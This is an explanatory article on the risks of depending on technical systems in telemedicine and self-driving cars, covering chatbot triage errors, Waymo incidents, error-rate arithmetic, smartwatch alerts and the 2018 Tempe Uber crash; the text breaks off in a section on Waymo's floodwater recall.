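# Dependence on accurate technical systems in telemedicine and autonomous driving, and the danger of their errors

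## Telemedicine, self-driving cars and what it means to depend on them

Telemedicine is diagnosis, advice, treatment or monitoring by a clinician or software in a different place from the patient. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions, with no human driver supervising. Their engineering has little in common, but they share a safety problem because in both, people act on a technical system's output when nobody present can tell whether it is right.

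In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, volunteers read medical scenarios and asked AI chatbots what to do. Two volunteers described the same headache in slightly different words. One called it "the worst headache I've ever had", and a chatbot said to go to the emergency room immediately. The other left that phrase out and was told to take aspirin and stay home. The condition in the scenario was life-threatening, as Andrew Bean, a co-author of the study, explains in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. The patients were imaginary, but a real person with that headache would have had no way to spot the bad answer, because doing so takes the medical knowledge they had gone to the chatbot for.

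On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi halted, then drove round the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing near students who were getting off. The car had no safety operator, and the students could not check its decision before it drove past them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA's summary of the case, lists no injuries but rates the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high.

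Reliance, or dependence, means acting on a system's output without an independent check that could catch an error in time. Asking the same chatbot again is not really an independent check. A passenger who looks up when the taxi is already passing the bus can check the software independently, but too late to prevent the error. A technical error is a wrong, missing or late output, and it can come from a sensor, a program, a trained model or a communication link.

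### Forms of telemedicine

The US agency CMS runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Its *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) defines telehealth broadly as the exchange of medical information between sites by electronic communication to improve a patient's health. This definition covers arrangements with very different risks, depending on who or what makes the medical judgement.

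In a video consultation, a clinician still makes the medical judgement. The technical system mostly provides the video link, and its errors include a frozen picture or washed-out colour that makes a rash look milder than it is. The clinician can often notice the poor colour and ask the patient to move to a window.

A triage chatbot takes over part of the judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means rating a case's urgency too low, and over-triage means rating it too high. Some chatbots are made for health questions. In January 2026 alone, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare and Amazon One Medical launched an assistant that connects patients to clinical care if they report urgent symptoms. But many people ask a general chatbot, which nobody has validated for medical use. That is one reason the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked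 misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026).

Other software analyzes images. A nurse might photograph a patient's retina, and the software returns either "refer to a specialist" or "rescreen in a year". If no eye doctor looks at the photograph, the patient's next year of care depends on that one result. Home monitoring is continuous. A glucose sensor or blood-pressure cuff sends readings to a server, which alerts a nurse when a value crosses a threshold. Missing readings can be dangerous, because a patient whose sensor has stopped transmitting may look to the clinic like a patient with nothing wrong.

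### Driver assistance and automated driving

A car with driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise throughout. The engineering body SAE International grades driving features from Level 0 to Level 5, and the most important boundary for reliance is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the feature controls steering and speed together while the driver watches the road and intervenes when needed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 system may still require a human to take over. A Level 4 system must operate without human help within its permitted conditions, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* explains that the level applies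 to a feature in a given setting, not permanently to the vehicle, which buyers could easily miss.

The driver of a Level 2 car is, at least in principle, the independent check on the system, but nobody on board a driverless taxi has that job. Regulators have begun to write rules for this situation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that a UN working party's draft of January 2026 required a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations that June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

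A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. This domain can shrink, as it did when Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 before returning them at the end of July.

In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it. For example, if a removal van blocks the lane, the person might confirm that the car may pass on the other side. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4 per 100 rides and one every 200 miles. Driverless cars therefore still rely on remote staff at times, and those staff can make mistakes too.

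When a system cannot continue safely, it should reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. For example, a car whose main sensor fails might pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. Some UN drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs call this fallback state a "mitigated risk condition", which is perhaps more accurate, since a stopped car on a fast road still carries some risk.

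### Two ways of being wrong

A false negative occurs when a system fails to flag a condition that is present, and a false positive occurs when it flags one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a triage tool and 100 of them need emergency care. If the tool sends 90 of those 100 to hospital, its sensitivity is 90%, and the ten it tells to stay home are false negatives. If it tells 810 of the other 900 to stay home, its specificity is also 90%, and the remaining 90 are false positives. Half of the 180 people it sends to hospital then have no emergency, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both high.

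In a second study that KIOS describes, researchers presented medical scenarios to chatbots directly. The chatbots rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, so their sensitivity for that set of cases was 48%. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, a co-author, said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but made mistakes in more complicated scenarios where it had to judge how long the patient could wait. The sensitivity must therefore depend a good deal on the mix of cases. OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT.

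The same terms apply to driving. Braking hard for a plastic bag is a false positive, and treating a flooded lane as passable is a false negative. Both errors can cause harm, since even needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

### From fault to injury

The flooded lane is a real example. In April 2026 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,791 of its cars after one of them entered a flooded, impassable road during severe weather in San Antonio. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives enough detail to trace how the fault led to danger. The fault was a software defect that had no effect on a dry road. On a higher-speed road with standing water, it produced a wrong output, which was to slow down and then carry on. The resulting wrong action was driving into the water. NHTSA said a car can then lose control, which raises the risk of a crash or an injury.

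The sequence from fault to injury can be interrupted at any step. Waymo immediately tightened the weather limits on its cars to keep them out of the conditions that trigger the fault, and every affected car got an interim software update. A full remedy was still in development in mid-May. In Atlanta, the fault led to the wrong action but not to injury.

A driverless car's output is a command to the steering and brakes, so it takes effect almost immediately. In telemedicine, a person usually has to act on the output first. The chatbot's mistaken answer harms nobody until the patient follows it and stays home, and someone else could still notice the mistake before then.

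KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care. A falsely reassuring answer can lead these people to skip the appointment at which a doctor might have caught the error.

The error in the headache case could also have happened without any defect in the code. The user left out a detail and it never came up in the exchange, whereas Bean says doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that patients would not think to mention. Across the study, participants identified the condition about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43% of the time. OpenAI says the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since corrected some of these problems. The fault lay in how the person and the software worked together, so a test of the software alone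 would miss it.

### Inaccuracy and unavailability

A system can also fail people by being unavailable. About 12 million Americans cannot use telehealth because broadband is missing or too slow where they live, according to *Broadband still a barrier to telehealth adoption, study finds* (Wicklund, 2026). Unavailability does harm, but the people affected generally know about it and can look for something else, whereas an inaccurate answer looks just like an accurate one. A system that stops working after people have begun to rely on it, such as a home monitor that loses its connection overnight, falls between these cases. It counts as a technical error because the output is missing.

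Designers can trade errors for gaps in service. When Waymo paused freeway driving, its cars could no longer make errors there. Hubbard finds that the pause coincided with a drop in California rides, from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 a week in July and August.

The trade-off is harder to judge in medicine, where the alternative to a flawed answer may be no answer. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health questions said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, argues that the advice is "substantially better than nothing", though no replacement for a doctor. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School also sees value in the tools but discourages people from using them to triage emergencies. These positions are compatible, because advice that is better than nothing for the average question can still be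 too risky in an emergency, where a single miss can be fatal.

### Time, feedback and the safe default

A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres every second. Anything that corrects a wrong steering command must be on board and already running, because a remote assistant can't read the scene and reply in that time. Most medical errors leave more time for correction, but this helps only if someone rechecks the case. In the triage study, one chatbot failed to send a diabetic emergency to hospital. A patient with that condition may have hours, and a patient with a wrong scan result may have months.

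That depends on feedback, which is easier to get when an error causes a crash. In the United States, operators of automated driving systems must report crashes to NHTSA, including minor contact that allegedly caused damage. Waymo points out that crashes involving human drivers are recorded less strictly, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes among them are not reported to the police. Errors that don't cause a collision are harder to track. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta school bus incident from a media report and could only infer that there had been similar incidents.

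In medicine, feedback on wrong answers is usually missing. Someone who takes the aspirin and gets worse may go to a hospital where nobody asks about the chatbot. KFF found that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so for about four in ten, no professional had a chance to correct the answer. While 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, this is weak evidence of accuracy because most of them had no way to measure it.

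Autonomous driving and telemedicine differ most in what a system can do when it cannot make a reliable decision. A car can usually stop, which removes most of the energy from a potential crash, though stopping can be dangerous on a level crossing or in a live freeway lane. Telemedicine has no equally safe default, because an untreated illness may get worse while a decision is delayed. The closest option is to hand the case to a clinician, which works only if one is available. Sending everyone to hospital would protect the individual patient but produce a great many false positives, and the crowding would delay care for real emergencies.

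### Scale of use

In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. By the time its total had passed 170 million miles, Waymo reported more than four million a week, and its total without a human driver reached 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026. The company gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 US cities by late October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, as Hubbard reports from state regulatory data. Its cars carried no rider for 47.9% of their miles there that quarter. An error on those miles still endangers people on the street, so miles measure exposure to that danger better than rides do.

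Telehealth use in Medicare has fallen since 2020. CMS counts 14.8 million telehealth users in the traditional fee-for-service programme in 2020, or 48% of those who received an eligible service, and 6.4 million, or 23%, in 2025. Among commercially insured Americans, 18.4% of patients had a telehealth claim in the first quarter of 2026, up from 17.3% the quarter before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth utilization rises 10.1%* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth plateaus in primary care* reports that telehealth's share of primary care appointments stayed around 6–7% from mid-2023 to October 2025. Much of the telehealth outside primary care is for mental health. HealthDay's *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions* (2026) reports that telehealth accounted for 45.1% of Medicare patients' mental health visits in 2021–2023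 and 3.3% of their other visits.

Chatbot use is growing much faster. A second KFF poll (2026), taken in May, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Estimates of the total vary with the question. The first KFF poll found that 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year, while West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts users at one adult in four, or more than 66 million people. OpenAI says that over 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day. None of these counts covers image-reading software or home sensors, so they understate how much remote care relies on automated output. They suggest that the fastest-growing form of telemedicine involves no clinician.

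## How reliance multiplies the harm from an error

The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm a system will do. A simple formula separates it from the other things that matter:

H = N × e × (1 − c) × s

H is the number of injuries, and N is the number of times people use the system. The error rate, e, is the share of uses that produce a wrong output. The share of those errors that someone or something catches in time is c, and s is the share of uncaught errors that injure somebody. Reliance lowers c, which is close to zero for a patient who follows a chatbot's advice without asking anyone else.

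A hypothetical triage service is used a million times a year and is wrong 2% of the time, so it makes 20,000 errors. Nurses read the answers before the service sends them and catch 80% of the errors, so 4,000 get through. If 5% of those lead to an injury, the service injures 200 people a year.

The developer then releases a version that is wrong only 1% of the time, half as often as before. The nurses notice that the answers are nearly always right, begin to skim them, and catch only 40% of the errors. Of the 10,000 errors the service now makes, 6,000 get through and 300 cause an injury, which is 50% more injuries than before.

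### When a more accurate system does more harm

If N and s stay the same, harm rises from version 1 to version 2 whenever e₂(1 − c₂) is greater than e₁(1 − c₁). Rearranged, the condition is:

(1 − c₂) / (1 − c₁) > e₁ / e₂

A more accurate system does more harm only if the share of errors that go uncaught grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the error rate halved while the uncaught share tripled, from 20% to 60%. At that lower error rate, the better version does more harm than the old one if people catch fewer than 60% of its errors.

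The share of errors that get past the nurses started at 20% and can't exceed 100%, so it could grow fivefold at most. If the new version's error rate had been below 0.4%, a fifth of the original 2%, harm would have fallen even if the nurses had stopped reading altogether. In general, a new system with no checking is safer than the old one with checking if e₂ is less than e₁(1 − c₁). A hospital that plans to drop a human check should therefore compare the new software alone with the old software and its checkers together, rather than with the old software alone.

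The condition also implies that the problem arises only where people were already catching many errors. A driverless taxi has no driver to grow complacent, so halving its error rate should roughly halve the harm, provided its onboard checks and remote staff catch the same share of errors as before. Driver assistance is more exposed to the problem, as is medical software whose output a clinician signs off. How much people's checking declines as a system improves is an empirical question, but they do let many errors through. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI model's suggestions on hard questions adopted 61% of the wrong ones, compared with 77% of the right ones.

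N can also grow, because a better system attracts more users. Total harm may then rise even as the harm per use falls. Whether that is bad depends on what the new users would have done without the system.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies averages, which is safe only if errors are similar. Suppose that half of the original 20,000 errors were glaring and the nurses caught all of them, while they caught 60% of the subtle half, so the overall catch rate was still 80%. An update that removes all the glaring errors cuts e to 1%, but c falls to 60% even though the nurses work exactly as before. The same 4,000 subtle errors get through, and harm stays at 200. A falling catch rate therefore does not prove that people have become careless.

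The share of uncaught errors that cause injury, s, can also change with e. If an update fixes mistakes about colds but not strokes, s rises, and a rise from 5% to 10% would cancel the benefit of halving the error rate. An update that fixes the stroke mistakes first would cut harm by much more than half. It is more accurate to calculate e × (1 − c) × s separately for each kind of error, add up the results and multiply by N. This requires data on each kind, and data is scarcest for rare, severe errors.

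Errors in autonomous driving vary widely in how dangerous they are. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out that standard scores penalise a detector equally for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane and for missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They estimated how hard a vehicle would have to brake or swerve because of each error in two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They chose the thresholds themselves, and their method replays recordings, so it can't show how a real car would have responded.

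Whether an error hurts anyone also depends on the situation in which it occurs. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the rate of perception errors by the chance of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision. It estimates that chance at about 20%, using drone recordings of German motorways to count the time a car spent behind a braking vehicle or closing on a slower one. To go 100,000 hours between serious collisions, roughly what human drivers achieve on those roads, a car could then miss an object in a potentially serious way only once in 20,000 hours.

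Finally, the formula leaves out the errors that checkers introduce by overruling correct answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three, used by people who follow it two times in three. Their combined accuracy is 100% if they overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but a third if they overrule it only when it is right. As people follow the AI more often, both extremes move towards the AI's own accuracy. Someone who overrules only one answer in ten can't get above about 77%, however good their judgement.

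### Base rates

The error rate e also lumps false negatives and false positives together. Their balance depends on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of the people tested who have the condition. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, uses it to give the chance that a positive result is right, known as the positive predictive value:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

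The numerator is the share of people who test positive and have the condition, and the denominator is the share who test positive. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the counts per 100,000 people are as follows.

| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the condition | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| True positives | 900 | 18,000 |
| False negatives | 100 | 2,000 |
| Don't have the condition | 99,000 | 80,000 |
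| False positives | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| True negatives | 89,100 | 72,000 |
| Chance that a positive is right | 8.3% | 69.2% |
| Chance that a negative is right | 99.9% | 97.3% |

At 1% prevalence, only 900 of the 10,800 positive results are correct. The test's error rates are the same as at 20% prevalence, but healthy people now outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so a 10% false positive rate produces far more false positives than true ones. A shortcut is to divide the sensitivity by the false positive rate, which here gives 90 / 10 = 9. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by nine, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99.

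The test makes 10,000 errors in both columns, so e is 10% in each, but it misses twenty times as many ill people at 20% prevalence. If a missed illness does more damage than a false alarm, two clinics could use the same test with the same error rate and see very different amounts of harm.

Prevalence matters for telemedicine because software often moves from the hospital, where many patients are ill, to the home, where few are. A condition can also be rare in both places. Viz HCM, a program that reads hospital heart tracings for signs of an abnormally thick heart muscle, has a specificity of 99.1%. But at a prevalence of 0.2%, only 13.7% of its positive results are correct, according to a clearance file published by the FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices.

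### Smartwatch alerts for high blood pressure

The same file covers an Apple Watch feature, cleared in September 2025, that warns people of possible high blood pressure. An optical sensor records the pulse of blood at the wrist, and a trained model scores each recording. The user's phone sends an alert if the scores over 30 days form a suspicious pattern.

In Apple's trial, people with no diagnosis of hypertension wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. The watch's hypertension alerts had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. PMDA, Japan's regulator of drugs and medical devices, gives the raw counts. Of 343 people who got an alert, 243 had hypertension. Another 331 people had hypertension but got no alert.

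The low sensitivity was largely deliberate. Apple (2025) explains that the algorithm aims to limit false positives while still alerting a significant portion of people with hypertension, and the trial's targets were only 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity. This is reasonable for a product with so many healthy users, since each false alarm causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary appointment. However, it also makes the absence of an alert only weak evidence that a user does not have hypertension.

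The chance that a smartwatch user has hypertension despite getting no alert depends on the user's age. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes an analysis that applied the trial's error rates to US survey data on adults unaware of having hypertension. For people under 30, an alert raises the chance of hypertension from 14% to 47%, and no alert lowers it to 10%. For people 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, and no alert lowers it only to 34%. Among 100,000 people in the older group, about 26,500 of the 45,000 with hypertension would get no alert.

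The gap between the age groups is probably somewhat narrower than those figures suggest. Using the same sensitivity and specificity at every age reproduces them, but in the trial the feature had lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60. That would make an alert more reliable in younger users, and less reliable in older ones, than the figures suggest. The absence of an alert would still be unreliable, leaving about a third of older users with a condition they don't know about.

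In the harm formula, the main chance to catch a miss is an ordinary cuff measurement, which US guidelines recommend every year from the age of 40. The researchers worry that some people will be reassured when they get no alert and skip this measurement, which would lower c for those the watch misses. Apple's own instructions warn that people who get no alert may still have hypertension. With an estimated 30 million Apple Watch users in the US and 200 million worldwide, N is large enough for even a small change in behaviour to matter. The analysis estimates probabilities and did not measure whether anyone skipped a check.

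A correct alert can also fail to help, because the patient may not act on it. In *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts*, Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026) followed 3,820 Japanese adults aged 60 or over who were being treated for hypertension. For three months, participants used a home blood-pressure monitor that also records the heart's rhythm and checks it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The monitor alerted 1,700 of them, and cardiologists confirmed the condition in 220 of those (12.9%). Only 23.5% of those who got an alert reported seeing a doctor about it within three months.

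Kakei and colleagues accept that ignoring a single alert may have been reasonable, given how few were correct. But 105 of the 220 people confirmed to have the condition had no recorded diagnosis after a year, though the number undiagnosed may be lower because a fifth of the 220 did not return the final questionnaire. Even so, the false alarms probably kept some people with the condition from being diagnosed, because users could not tell correct alerts from false ones.

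The false alarms were partly due to repeated testing, which gives even a very accurate monitor many chances to be wrong about each user. The study asked participants for two recordings each morning and two each evening, or about 360 over three months. The monitor alerted 41% of those without a confirmed case at least once. If false alarms struck at random, an error in about one recording in 700 would be enough to produce that figure.

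### Momentary and persistent errors

Errors often aren't random, which can greatly change how many people they affect. If the Apple Watch had an independent 7.7% chance of wrongly alerting a healthy user in each 30-day period, only 62% of healthy users would get through six periods without a false alert. In a longer study of 187 people without hypertension, the figure was 86.4%. Most of those who got a false alert got it in the first month, which suggests that the errors cluster in particular people. If misses cluster in the same way, wearing the watch for longer will uncover fewer missed cases than it would if misses were independent.

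For a self-driving car, the distinction can determine whether there is a crash. Suppose the car's sensors capture ten frames a second, and it passes 100 objects, each in view for ten seconds. The detector then has 10,000 chances to detect an object, and it misses 1% of them.

Suppose a car's detector scores 99% on 100 objects over 100 frames, at ten frames a second. If the misses are independent, each object disappears for about one frame on average. At 65 miles an hour the car covers 2.9 metres in that time, and its tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, can fill the gap by treating the object as still there. But the detector would also score 99% if it detected 99 of the objects in every frame and never detected the last one. The car would then drive 290 metres towards an undetected object, which is far more dangerous than a hundred single-frame misses spread across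 all the objects.

The difference is just as large for shorter gaps. If misses were independent, the chance of missing an object in five given frames in a row, or half a second, would be 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. For a car that always had another vehicle ahead, this would happen about once in 280,000 hours. Yet a gap that short can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the simulations ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

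Whether a sensor's errors are independent from one frame to the next depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that keeps misjudging an oncoming vehicle's position, and therefore its speed, which could lead to a dangerous left turn. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent in each frame, but an error caused by the way the other vehicle's surface reflects the sensor's signal recurs in every frame, so further frames don't correct it.

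Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how the duration of detection failures affects collisions by making a simulated car lose sight of the vehicle it was following. Collisions fell as the car detected that vehicle in up to about 75% of frames, but no further above that level. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with poor detection overall, the car could avoid a crash if each gap was short.

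However, brief errors can sometimes be harmful. In another test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed the road. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame, which would have earned a perfect score for detection alone, but it kept losing the track, so each detection looked like a new person. Without a track, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that the pedestrian and the car would cross paths. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, the car failed to brake. The researchers compare this with a fatal crash involving an experimental self-driving car in March 2018.

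Counting frames can distort a safety estimate in the other direction too. Oboril and colleagues note that their model gives the same error rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for 100 misses lasting five frames each, despite the large practical difference. When they tried the model on an academic detector, it had three serious misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, lasting 17 frames in total. The model counted each frame as an error and predicted a serious collision about every 25 minutes. Counting each miss once would have made that interval almost six times longer, at more than two hours. Neither figure describes a commercial car, which would combine several kinds of sensor.

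In real sensor data, Kaul and colleagues found that a detector failed to register a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The braking needed to avoid it peaked at only 2.4 metres per second squared, well short of an emergency stop, because both vehicles were slowing down and eventually stopped. They also found a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds. Braking for it would have been mild at any one moment, but would have slowed the car by about 26 kilometres an hour over the whole period.

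## How errors arise in a self-driving car

A self-driving car turns sensor readings into steering and braking in a series of steps. In many designs, each step is a separate piece of software that uses the previous step's output. An early mistake can therefore pass through the later steps even if they work as designed.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is doing 30 miles an hour on a city street. A cyclist is riding near the kerb 40 metres ahead, and a parked van blocks her way a little further on. She will probably pull out into the car's path.

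A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar does the same with radio waves. The car also works out its position, often by matching sensor data to a detailed map. Low sun can wash out the camera images, heavy rain can scatter the laser light, and a van can hide a cyclist from every sensor at once.

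Detection and classification software turns this stream into a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a label such as "cyclist". It can miss the cyclist, merge her with the van or report an object where there is only a shadow. It can also detect her but mislabel her, and later steps use the label to predict how she will move.

Tracking software then gives each object a history, a speed and a direction. At 5 metres a second, the cyclist moves half a metre between frames a tenth of a second apart. If each measured position can be off by 20 centimetres, a speed calculated from two consecutive frames can be off by 4 metres a second, almost as much as her actual speed. Using positions a full second apart reduces the possible error to 0.4 metres a second. The software loses that precision if it loses her history or mixes it up with another object's.

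Prediction software uses the tracks, labels and map to predict the paths each object might follow over the next few seconds. For the cyclist, it might give a 90% chance that she pulls out and a 10% chance that she stops behind the van. It fails if it leaves out the path she takes or assigns it a very low probability. Some error is unavoidable because she may not have decided yet.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. If the system correctly predicts that the cyclist will pull out, the planner should slow the car and stay behind her, but a badly designed planner might speed up to pass her first. The planner can't brake hard for every cyclist who might swerve, because the car would keep stopping unnecessarily.

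Finally, control software converts the plan into steering angles and brake pressure. It fails when the car doesn't respond as the plan assumed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops from 30 miles an hour in about 13 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 22 metres.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental system was driving the modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

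The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the US. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's recordings to reconstruct the final seconds before it hit a woman. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no faults during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software then labelled her and predicted her path.

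| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
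| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. With no history, it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. Discarding her earlier positions was the same kind of failure as the lost tracks in the simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues.

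Even a correct label might not have been enough for Uber's software to predict that the woman would cross the road, because it assigned pedestrians that goal only near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The car had been recording her position for several seconds, and a tracker that kept those positions regardless of the label would have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane.

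At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path to the right of the woman, whom the system treated as a stationary object. The path would have been reasonable if she had been stationary. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her.

Braking within the limits Uber had set could no longer stop the car in time either. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From 45 miles an hour, the car would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away, would have left just enough room to stop.

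When avoiding a collision required harder braking than this, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began.

After the second had passed, the car still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system to respond in that case with an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 miles an hour.

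Judging by the NTSB's figures, the car would probably still have hit the woman without the delay, but much more slowly. It was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that stretch of road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly, but real brakes take a moment to do so.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and didn't depend on Uber's changing labels. Uber's setup switched it off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked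 perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic.

That left the operator as the only safeguard that could work in time. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and records show that her phone's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that the operator had a clear view of the woman from the moment the radar detected her. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

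### Changes after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, its software kept an object's history even if the object's label changed, and it allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian intended to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

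Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking in time to avoid her. This shows that the changes addressed the known failure. Because engineers had already studied that scene closely, the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle scenes they had not thought of.

Uber also reported that false alarms had not increased without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at 25 miles an hour needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45, so it can wait longer for better evidence before it brakes. The result therefore doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45.

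Federal rules changed more slowly. When the NTSB published its findings in late 2019, NHTSA had set no safety standards for automated driving systems, and developers did not have to send it safety self-assessments. NHTSA has since made crash reports mandatory. Companies have also begun running taxis with no operator on board, so the software must now catch many errors that Uber had left to a person.

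### Detecting floodwater and driving into it

A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still drive into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty robotaxi in San Antonio detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The water swept the car into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*.

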